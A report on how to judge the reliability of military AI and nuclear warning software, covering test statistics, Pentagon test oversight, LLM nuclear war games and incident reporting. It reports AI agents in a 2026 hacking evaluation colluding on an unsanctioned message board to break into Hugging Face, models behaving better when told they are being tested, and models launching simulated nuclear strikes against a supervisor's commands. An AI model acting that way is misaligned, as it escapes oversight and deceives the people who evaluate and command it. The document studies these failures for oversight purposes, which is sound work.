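This is because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw this effect in test data from a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the system had run for 22 times its expected time to the next failure, and at the 130th, for 70 times. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

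Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a failure-free record justifies if nothing else is known about a program. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, it must first run for a billion hours without one. An engineer who wants an even chance of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must believe before testing that the program has that chance.

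*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) resists setting a single numerical ceiling on what anyone can show. It points out that some reactor protection systems could in principle consist of a few lines of code, while air traffic control is a huge network of interacting programs. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Requirements have also grown stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for a reactor twenty years earlier.

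Tests are much better at showing that a system misses such a limit than that it meets one. If a weapon really failed only once in 10 million engagements, the chance of seeing any failure in 300 trials would be about 3 in 100,000. A single genuine failure would therefore be overwhelming evidence that the weapon does not meet the limit, whereas 300 trials without one would be almost no evidence that it does. If officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that warning software is faulty enough to cause 5 accidental launches in 100,000 years, ten years without an accidental launch should barely change their estimate, because software that faulty would go that long without one 99.95 per cent of the time.

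### Why AI makes the calculation less reliable

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the system does not change afterwards. All three conditions are hard to meet for AI in combat.

Combat rarely matches the mix of conditions in a test. In an illustrative test, a system completes 300 engagements without failure, 280 in clear air and 20 in smoke. Together, the 300 trials put the failure rate for that mix below about 1 per cent, but the 20 smoky trials put the failure rate in smoke only below about 14 per cent. The 14 per cent bound is the one that applies to a battle in smoke. The problem is older than AI. Cluster munitions, for example, have often left more duds in combat than in tests. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers cannot test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, because they have no good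 measure of how the two differ.

Engineers can allow for rough conditions by overloading a bridge in tests, because a bridge that holds twice the expected weight will probably hold the expected weight. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software offers no such margin because it tends to fail on particular combinations of events, not simply when some strain gets too high. For example, a vision model may handle thick smoke but fail on thin smoke with the sun behind it.

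Test results are a poorer guide to failures in use when there is an adversary, who can choose the conditions and repeat any trick that works. Testers can hire people to attack the system, and each trick they find is useful evidence. But how many they find depends on their skill and how long they have. If a team finds nothing in two weeks, there is no formula like the rule of three for estimating what another army might find in two years.

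Identical copies can make a test look larger than it is. If 30 drones run the same model and fly the same ten scenarios, the test produces 300 engagements. But copies of a model that receive the same picture will usually give the same answer, so the test may contain only about ten independent trials. In that case, a test with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 26 per cent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed at the same time, so engineers could not calculate the chance of a joint failure by multiplying the agents' separate failure rates.

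Updates can invalidate earlier test results. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system stops being valid when its model, data or connected tools change, and that any affected part needs new tests. A developer who retrains a model every month, and can run 300 trials a month, may never get the bound below 1 per cent for the version in service. Rerunning the old trials will catch some new errors, but the update may have introduced others that those trials don't cover. Even a fix can introduce errors, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the only apparent way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

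According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), recent general-purpose models also often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a trial may not carry over to real use.

### Some recent test failures

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in US Navy trials of autonomous boats. In one, a boat stalled off California during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best models. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat ran into it and flew over its deck. Some weeks earlier, another autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Reuters' sources blamed software failures combined with human error, and the Pentagon paused a contract with one supplier of the control software.

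Neither accident involved a weapon choosing the wrong target. The towing accident could have killed someone, but it would not appear in a count of completed missions. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of trials, but the two accidents were enough to justify a pause, because stopping a trial programme does little harm and both accidents pointed to faults that engineers could look for.

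A larger failure came in a civilian test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Pan and colleagues point out that cyber evaluations of this kind reduce or switch off ordinary safeguards, so the rate of bad behaviour may not match the rate in normal use. The case still matters for testing swarms because the agents communicated, so it would have been badly wrong to treat them as 1,200 independent trials.

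### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, during development and under conditions close to combat. Testers must consider enemies who adapt and look for unexpected behaviour from interactions between parts of the system. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data. These rules apply whichever process the Pentagon uses to buy the weapon.

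The directive also covers retesting. After the first operational test, the armed forces must collect data on the weapon as the Pentagon's test office directs. They must test later changes to ensure critical safety features still work, using automated tools and simulation where feasible. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new search mode, the test office can require extra tests of that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. An autonomous weapon that needed senior approval may need it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures it faces later change substantially.

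On paper, these rules address most of the problems above, but they leave open how many trials are enough. The standard of testing should fit the harm that an unintended engagement could do, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The directive gives no number, only the phrase "sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023) notes that the previous version used "ensure" and calls the new wording softer. It is also more realistic, since no test could ensure that a weapon will always work as expected. But "sufficient confidence" means little until someone states a failure rate and a confidence level, such as below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

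Congress may put some of this into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would specify criteria for testing. The U.S. Senate's proposed *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would require continuous monitoring for changes that call for new tests or a new legal review. The test office would do much of the work under both proposals.

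### Cuts to the test office

In 1983, Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The office checks the armed forces' testing of their own weapons and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth argued that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The staff cut looks larger when measured by authorised civilian posts. These fell from 126 to 30, and the budget was cut by almost 80 per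 cent, according to a letter from members of the congressional armed services committees published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The Pentagon's request for 2027 would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports, although Congress had already told the department to request enough for the office to do its legal duties.

Former officials told Defense One that halving the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office might make its second opinions worse but might not affect safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). The army, navy and air force still run their own tests, so the cut will not necessarily reduce the number of trials.

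A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The congressional letter gives more of GAO's findings. The number of weapon programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. Staff lost access to central test data for about two months when the Pentagon ended its contract with the research institute that managed the data. The office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes using a faster route for developing weapons, and GAO reported concerns that the armed forces might be using such routes to avoid operational tests.

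This makes a clean test report weaker evidence, because fewer independent people have checked whether the trials were realistic and every failure was counted. It doesn't show that a particular autonomous weapon is unsafe. A lack of reported failures is also harder to interpret. According to the letter, by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, so outsiders have lost one of their few ways of learning about failures.

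### What other evidence can add

Most engineers don't rely on test counts alone. They can also analyse a system's parts, simulate its use, introduce it in stages and set out the whole argument in a safety case.

**Component analysis** tests each part of a system separately when testing the whole is infeasible. In the earlier example of false threat reports, the automatic checks, operators and commanders let through 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 respectively. Testing them separately would take 300, 300 and 3,000 trials without an error. Testing the whole chain directly would take 30 million false reports, which would take 3 million years to accumulate at ten a year.

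The saving depends on the safeguards failing independently. To avoid that assumption, testers would have to show commanders only the false reports that had got past both the checks and the operators. Finding 3,000 of those would take 30 million false reports, which would eliminate the saving.

Butler and Finelli show how much this assumption can change the estimated risk. In their example, three versions of a program run side by side once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. The system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at the same time. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they do not, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing can easily miss the difference, since versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably get through a century of testing without a joint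 failure.

Experiments suggest that this worry is justified. In a study described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Component analysis is therefore most convincing when physical differences keep the components from failing together, as with a radar and an infrared satellite that feed separate teams. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that it is also practical only when there are few components and they interact in simple ways. A nuclear command network with more than 100 systems is a poor candidate for a full analysis, though engineers could still use the method on one branch of it.

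**Simulation** can supply huge numbers of trials. Butler and Finelli are pessimistic about testing in general, but they make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If such a system received one input a month and each trial took a tenth of a second, testing to a one-in-a-billion target would take only 16 days. Software that assesses missile alerts might qualify. With ten alerts a year, a limit of 1 in 10 million per year becomes 1 in 100 million per alert. Showing that the software meets this limit would take 300 million simulated alerts without a failure, or just under a year on one computer at the same speed.

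It is difficult to make the 300 million alerts realistic and to know the right answer to each. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test set-up then become the main limit on confidence. They had earlier suggested handling such doubts cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever a modelling assumption is wrong. On that assumption, if 1 real alert in 10,000 is unlike anything in the simulator, no number of simulated trials can bring the bound below 1 in 10,000. When simulations include human decisions, as in war games played by language models, testers also have to show that the simulated people behave like real ones.

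Simulation is very good at finding faults. A failure in a realistic simulated case is a reason to act, because engineers can examine the case and decide whether it could really happen. But simulated successes, however many, are reassuring only about situations the simulator's designers thought of.

**Staged fielding** avoids the problem of unrealistic tests by using the system in a limited way and watching what happens. A navy might first allow a defensive weapon to fire only at drones over open water, and widen its use after several thousand engagements without a failure. The evidence then comes from real conditions, but only those the navy has allowed so far. People nearby bear the risk while the navy learns. If the weapon fails in 1 of every 1,000 engagements on average, the navy should expect about three failures in 3,000, so this approach makes sense only where a single failure would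 be tolerable.

The safe way to test new nuclear warning software is to run it beside the existing system without letting anyone act on its output. Analysts can then count its false alarms and study what caused each one. If it produces ten a year, they will have a fair estimate of the rate within a few years. But they cannot measure how often it would miss a nuclear attack, because there have been no attacks to detect. They also cannot learn how a tired crew would respond to the software, because no crew relies on it during the test.

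Past success, even by the same developer, is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method of building software has produced n systems, all of them good, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one will be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good systems in a row, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will not be good.

A **safety case** is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, drawing on these kinds of evidence to support each step. Pan and colleagues describe a similar document for AI, a reliability case, which specifies the conditions of use, the measurements, the test results and the changes that would require new evidence. A safety case is useful mainly because it exposes assumptions. If the argument depends on operators checking the original radar data, an inspector can visit a warning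 centre and see whether they do. If they don't, officials have grounds for a restriction without waiting for a failure.

A safety case can draw only on evidence that has been collected. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Mathematical proofs also add only limited assurance. Proof tools have improved, and engineers might prove that a simple lock will stop a weapon from firing outside a set area, provided its position data are correct. But they cannot prove that a model will recognise a missile launcher, because nobody has written a complete mathematical definition of what one looks like.

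One practical response is to cap the reliability that software can be credited with, whatever its developers argue. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance for nuclear reactors under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to get it from separate protection. A similar cap on AI in nuclear warning would make states rely for most of their safety on independent sensors, procedures that give people time to check, and forces that do not have to launch on a warning.

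## Judging simulated crises played by language models

Some of the most widely reported evidence about AI and nuclear weapons comes from war games in which language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, play national leaders. A researcher writes a prompt that describes a country, its rival and a crisis, and lists the possible actions, which may range from talks or concessions to a nuclear strike. The model picks an action and usually gives reasons. In games with several turns, another program works out the consequences and adds them to the next prompt. The researcher then ranks the chosen actions by severity to measure how far the model escalated.

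These games cost little to run and can cover crises that have never happened. It is much harder to tell what a nuclear strike in one of them shows about software that an armed force might use.

### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that later researchers have reused. In each run, one model played all eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The countries tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

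The team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), notes that the most escalatory model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained on human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers like the ones people prefer. Rivera and colleagues did not consider GPT-4-Base representative of models in actual use.

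*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's actions. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show how often experts would have used nuclear weapons.

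### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number hidden from the models, with 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

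Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* publicised both percentages and quoted Payne calling the results "sobering".

The true share of games with a nuclear strike may be lower than 95 per cent. That figure counts every action numbered 450 or higher, including two threats to attack cities, at 850 and 950, so a game could count as nuclear use even if nobody fired a weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

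The figure also counts games, which contained about 31 choices on average. If each choice independently had a 9 per cent chance of reaching 450, about 95 per cent of games of that length would reach it at least once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level at most 11 per cent of the time.

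The post's main criticism is of the simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a signal, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The results are therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.2 would start such a war, although it did choose a campaign of several nuclear strikes in one of the two cases.

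GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model may seem restrained until it faces certain defeat. This is plausible, but the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, each side was told that its enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

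### The same model in three tests

Two other studies from 2026 also tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers on nuclear policy from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, threats and use made up 8 per cent of ERNIE's answers, the lowest share, and 23 per cent of GLM's, the highest.

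In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision at the end of a fixed story. Their side had nuclear weapons and the other did not, so launching guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt presented this as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. It did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every version. With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing but never when it was level or ahead.

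| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2 per cent of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis lasting many turns | 64 per cent of games, counting strategic threats and accidents |
| Touchent | Advise a side that can win at once by launching | 93 to 100 per cent of runs |

The percentages count different things, but that doesn't fully explain such a wide gap. A model's rate of simulated nuclear use in one game may be completely different in another.

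Small changes in wording can affect the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was comfortably ahead in Touchent's game, it launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the launch rate with the English prompt to 93 per cent. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, the average rate of nuclear threats and use was 10 per cent when the models advised the United States and 31 per cent when they advised North Korea. Some of that difference may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

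Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used this sensitivity to argue against Rivera and colleagues. They reran the version of the game that starts without a conflict, using one small model, Mistral-7B. Making the model's output less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57 per cent and reduced nuclear actions from roughly six across ten games to none. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

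The results show that operators can reduce escalation with little effort. However, the countries still escalated over the 14 days, and the experiment did not measure whether those that escalated less achieved their aims. If fewer than fifty extra words can halve the escalation score, a hurried officer's choice of words might also raise it.

The wording of a prompt can also make a model look safer than it is. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, how willing they would be to start a full-scale war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 20.7. When the prompt opened by saying that it was a test of alignment with human values, every model's score fell, and the average dropped to 7.3. The question did not involve nuclear weapons, but the result suggests that even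 the newest models can give reassuring answers in a safety test that they would not give elsewhere.

### Malfunction or obedience

Escalation by a model is a malfunction only if its designers and commanders intended something else. Touchent tells the model in the prompt that its leaders expect it to win, and launching always wins. In Payne's games, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Much of the escalation in these games was therefore competent play.

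The results are still a concern because real orders leave a lot unsaid. A commander who asks for a plan to win a border dispute does not expect to have to rule out destroying a defenceless country. A human planner would understand that limit, and a model that missed it would be malfunctioning even if it followed the words of the order exactly. Games that leave such limits out of the prompt are a reasonable way to look for this failure.

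Disobedience is a clearer malfunction because identifying it doesn't require a view about good strategy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes 2025 experiments by Xu and colleagues on 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. In some simulations, models launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands.

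Inconsistency is also a problem, whichever answer is right. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and the five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A planner who asked only once would not see this variation. Less random settings might make the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on these prompts and also recommended nuclear use most often.

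### The missing human comparison

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their nuclear scenarios to people. Payne contrasts the models with human leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but those leaders faced real consequences. Without such consequences, people in a war game may be more willing to use nuclear weapons than they would be in office. A fair comparison would put experts and models in the same game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) follows this design for other geopolitical crises. It gives models the briefings and options that human participants received and compares the severity of their choices.

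In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie argue that treating games between models as war games is a "category error". War games exist to study human judgement, and games without people provide data only about the models. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down.

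This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict human leaders' behavior. It matters less to an official deciding whether to restrict a language model, because that official needs data about models. If Panda and Reddie are right about the cause, planning software built on models trained on the same writing could have the same bias.

### What would count against a planning tool

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The proposals are for staff work. Elbaum and Panter imagine an officer at US European Command giving a model data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter an attack. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites simulated crises between models as evidence that language models could help with military planning, although others cite such simulations as a warning.

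A high rate of nuclear use in simulated crises is weak evidence against a planning tool unless the tool uses the same model or one that behaves similarly. Jensen and colleagues warn that a deployed system with its own instructions, documents and software may behave differently from the model they tested. The tool's task must also resemble the choice in the game. Drafting or ranking military options resembles that choice, but translating intercepted messages or tracking a missile does not.

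The escalation should also persist when testers reword the prompt and stop rewarding aggression, and it should exceed that of human planners given the same briefing. The tool's advice would also have to be able to affect a decision. A planner might delete a reckless option, although automation bias makes that an unreliable safeguard.

Fujimoto and Benz treat the simulations as early evidence of a danger that needs new arms-control research. The argument for acting early is that the games cost little to run and nobody can wait for real nuclear crises to get better data. Critics reply that the results are weak evidence about real systems because the scenarios are artificial and the models' behavior is sensitive to prompt wording. A failure should change an official's mind less if an acceptable tool would often fail the same test.

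Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that a planning tool is dangerous, meaning that it would recommend nuclear options too readily in a real crisis. Suppose also that, in a game that rewards escalation, 90 per cent of dangerous tools use nuclear weapons, but so do 80 per cent of acceptable ones. If the tool uses them in the game, the officials' estimate should rise only to about 5.6 per cent. If the tool instead fails a test based on its real work, which 90 per cent of dangerous tools but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones fail, the estimate should rise to about 32 per cent. Officials with a standard of proof of 20 per cent should therefore restrict the tool if it fails the test, but not if it uses nuclear weapons in the game.

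The published games are therefore a good reason to require a realistic test before a planning tool enters service, but a weak reason to withdraw a tool that has already passed one. In this example, passing the test would lower the estimate to about 0.6 per cent.

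## Keeping records of incidents and near misses

Some failures appear only after a system enters service. Most of the evidence about them comes from the people who use the system, and it is lost unless someone writes it down. A good record can expose a weakness after a near miss, before anyone dies. But a poor record can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### What a usable record contains

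Reporting rules should define a reportable event without reference to its cause. Suppose an operator approves a strike on a farmer's lorry that the software has labelled a missile launcher, and a pilot notices the mistake and holds fire. Nobody yet knows whether the camera, the model or the operator was at fault. If the rules cover only software failures, the unit can blame the operator and report nothing. It would be safer to require a report whenever someone approves an attack on something the commander did not intend to hit.

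A definition can also be too wide. In the earlier example, targeting software flagged 90 harmless lorries in a single survey, too many for an operator to report by hand. The software can log those errors automatically, so that people report only the ones that got past the first check. Analysts have to search the recordings separately for missed detections, because a crew cannot report a launcher it never saw.

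The record also needs a severity scale that reflects what nearly happened as well as what did. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro in 1961, a single switch prevented a nuclear detonation. A scale that counted the remaining safeguards would put the accident near the top, while one based only on the outcome would treat it as an ordinary air crash. For targeting software, the lowest level might be a wrong label that the operator rejected. A wrong label that the operator approved but a pilot caught would rank higher, and a strike on the wrong vehicle higher still.

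To turn a list of events into a failure rate, analysts need to know how many times the system could have failed. The US Air Force, for example, reports serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. For AI, the natural unit may be an engagement, a vehicle assessed or an alert. Analysts should break the count down by software version and conditions, since an update or a change of terrain can alter the failure rate.

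People also have to feel safe reporting. A well-known model is American aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

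Finally, someone outside the programme should read the reports. A programme's managers have a stake in its success, so they may see each event as a one-off. An outsider who reads reports from several programmes may also notice that two weapons using the same model have failed in the same way.

### What five misidentifications mean

Suppose a targeting system's record contains five misidentifications, and officials will tolerate no more than one in 10,000 uses. If crews have used the system 100 times, it has failed once in every 20 uses, far over the limit. If they have used it 100,000 times, it has failed once in every 20,000 uses and seems to be comfortably within the limit.

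That assumes crews reported every misidentification. If they reported only some, the true number is roughly the number of reports divided by the share reported.

| Share of misidentifications reported | Estimated true number | Rate over 100 uses | Rate over 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Half | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in ten | 50 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

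Under-reporting does not change the decision in the 100-use case, because the system does not meet the limit even on the reported figures. It can reverse the decision in the 100,000-use case, because if crews report only one misidentification in ten, the system fails five times as often as officials will tolerate.

Chance matters too, because five is a small number. Even with complete reporting, the method used earlier for test results would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate over 100,000 uses is below about 1 in 9,500, which is slightly above the limit.

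The overall rate can also hide differences between conditions, as in the earlier test that mixed clear air and smoke. If all five misidentifications occurred in 100 uses over a city, and none in 99,900 uses over open sea, the rate over the city is 1 in 20. Officials could reasonably keep using the system at sea and stop using it over cities.

Analysts can independently check recordings to estimate what share of errors crews report. If they find 20 misidentifications and crews had reported only two of them, crews seem to report about one in ten. Five reports in total would then imply about 50 misidentifications. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by tagging one catch and counting how many tagged fish turn up in the next.

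The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It would be 100 misidentifications if crews had reported one of the 20, and about 33 if they had reported three. It is also likely to be too low, because crews and analysts both tend to notice the most obvious errors.

Under-reporting also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, meaning that it would cause about ten failures a year, while an acceptable system would cause almost none. If crews report nine in ten failures, a year without reports cuts the probability of danger to less than 1 in 100,000. If they report one in ten, a dangerous system would have a 37 per cent chance of producing no reports, and the probability of danger falls only to about 1.9 per cent. Officials who restrict any system with more than a 1 per cent probability of danger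 should therefore permit this one in the first case and restrict it in the second.

### What the list of nuclear accidents left out

The US military has classified events involving nuclear weapons for decades. It uses the code word Broken Arrow for an accident, such as the loss of a weapon, a fire or explosion involving one, or radioactive contamination. A Bent Spear is a significant incident that falls short of an accident. In 2007, a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised the warheads were missing. The Air Force treated this as a Bent Spear. Dull Sword covers lesser safety problems, such as a defect in weapons-handling equipment. Nucflash, the category above Broken Arrow, covers an accidental or unauthorised launch or detonation that could start a war.

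This scale has two features that an AI record could borrow. It includes minor problems, so crews can report them without waiting for an accident. It also ranks some events by what they could lead to, even if they have caused little damage.

The public saw much less than the military recorded. In 1981 the Pentagon published a list of 32 nuclear weapon accidents from 1950 to 1980, of which 30 had happened by March 1968. The journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained a much longer record through a freedom of information request. The Guardian reported in 2013 that it contained at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968, involving 1,250 weapons. For that period, the official list averages one or two accidents a year, while the longer record averages nearly 40 accidents and incidents.

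A cover-up isn't needed to explain most of this gap. The official list included only accidents, while the longer record also included incidents, and Schlosser described some of the entries as trivial. Even experts' totals can vary with their definitions. Weaver, the Sandia engineer, counts more than 30 accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960, but the official list has 15 for those years.

The gap shows that a published list of accidents can be a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Lesser incidents are often the best warning of a serious accident, but the public list left them out, so outsiders who wanted to argue for safer weapons in the 1970s could not cite them. The ratio depends on where someone drew the line between an accident and an incident, so it would be a mistake to assume that it holds for AI and multiply a published count of AI accidents by 23.

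### The 2026 proposals in Congress

In 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways to collect reports about military AI. The two broadest began as parts of the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets policy for the Pentagon.

The Senate committee's draft would set up a repository to track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. A summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee calls it a "centralized incident reporting repository" and lists it with testing requirements and a legal basis for the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons. The draft would also require systems to record the data and logic they use to select targets. Those records could prove more useful than the repository, because analysts could use them to count how often crews used a weapon and to find errors that nobody reported. Neither account of the repository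 mentions a severity scale, a count of uses or access for people outside the Pentagon.

A House subcommittee proposed a separate programme in May. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (Brown, 2026) describes its two main definitions. A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved guardrails, or materially degrades performance. A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic problem that could affect a mission, create a safety risk, compromise the system's integrity or lead to unauthorised behaviour. The first definition would include many near misses, and the second would let people report a flaw before it caused an incident.

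The House programme would cover AI from development to use in the field, and the defence secretary would choose an official to run it. Members of the armed forces, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could make protected disclosures. However, Brown notes that the draft does not define "harm" or make clear who would have to report. If reporting were optional, the number of reports would depend heavily on each unit's habits.

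The Senate's bill also contains a stricter duty for large AI suppliers. Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) applies to companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a developer that has. These companies would have to report

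- known or suspected incidents that materially affect a model's security, integrity or availability, such as theft, sabotage or tampering with training data;
- "materially concerning model behavior", including deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action;
- their security practices, and the main ways in which someone could misuse their most powerful models.

A company would supply this information when it bid for a contract and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate. If it learned of an acute national security risk, it would have 72 hours to notify the defence secretary, who would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both chambers. The section would not require public disclosure. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that senators put forward a bill in October with similar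 aims, which includes reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

Section 1634 would be more useful for raising alarms than for measuring failure rates. It would clearly require a report if a model were stolen or deceptive, but might not if a targeting model mislabelled one lorry in ten, as its developer had said it would. A small company whose software guides a few hundred drones could fall below the contract threshold for reporting.

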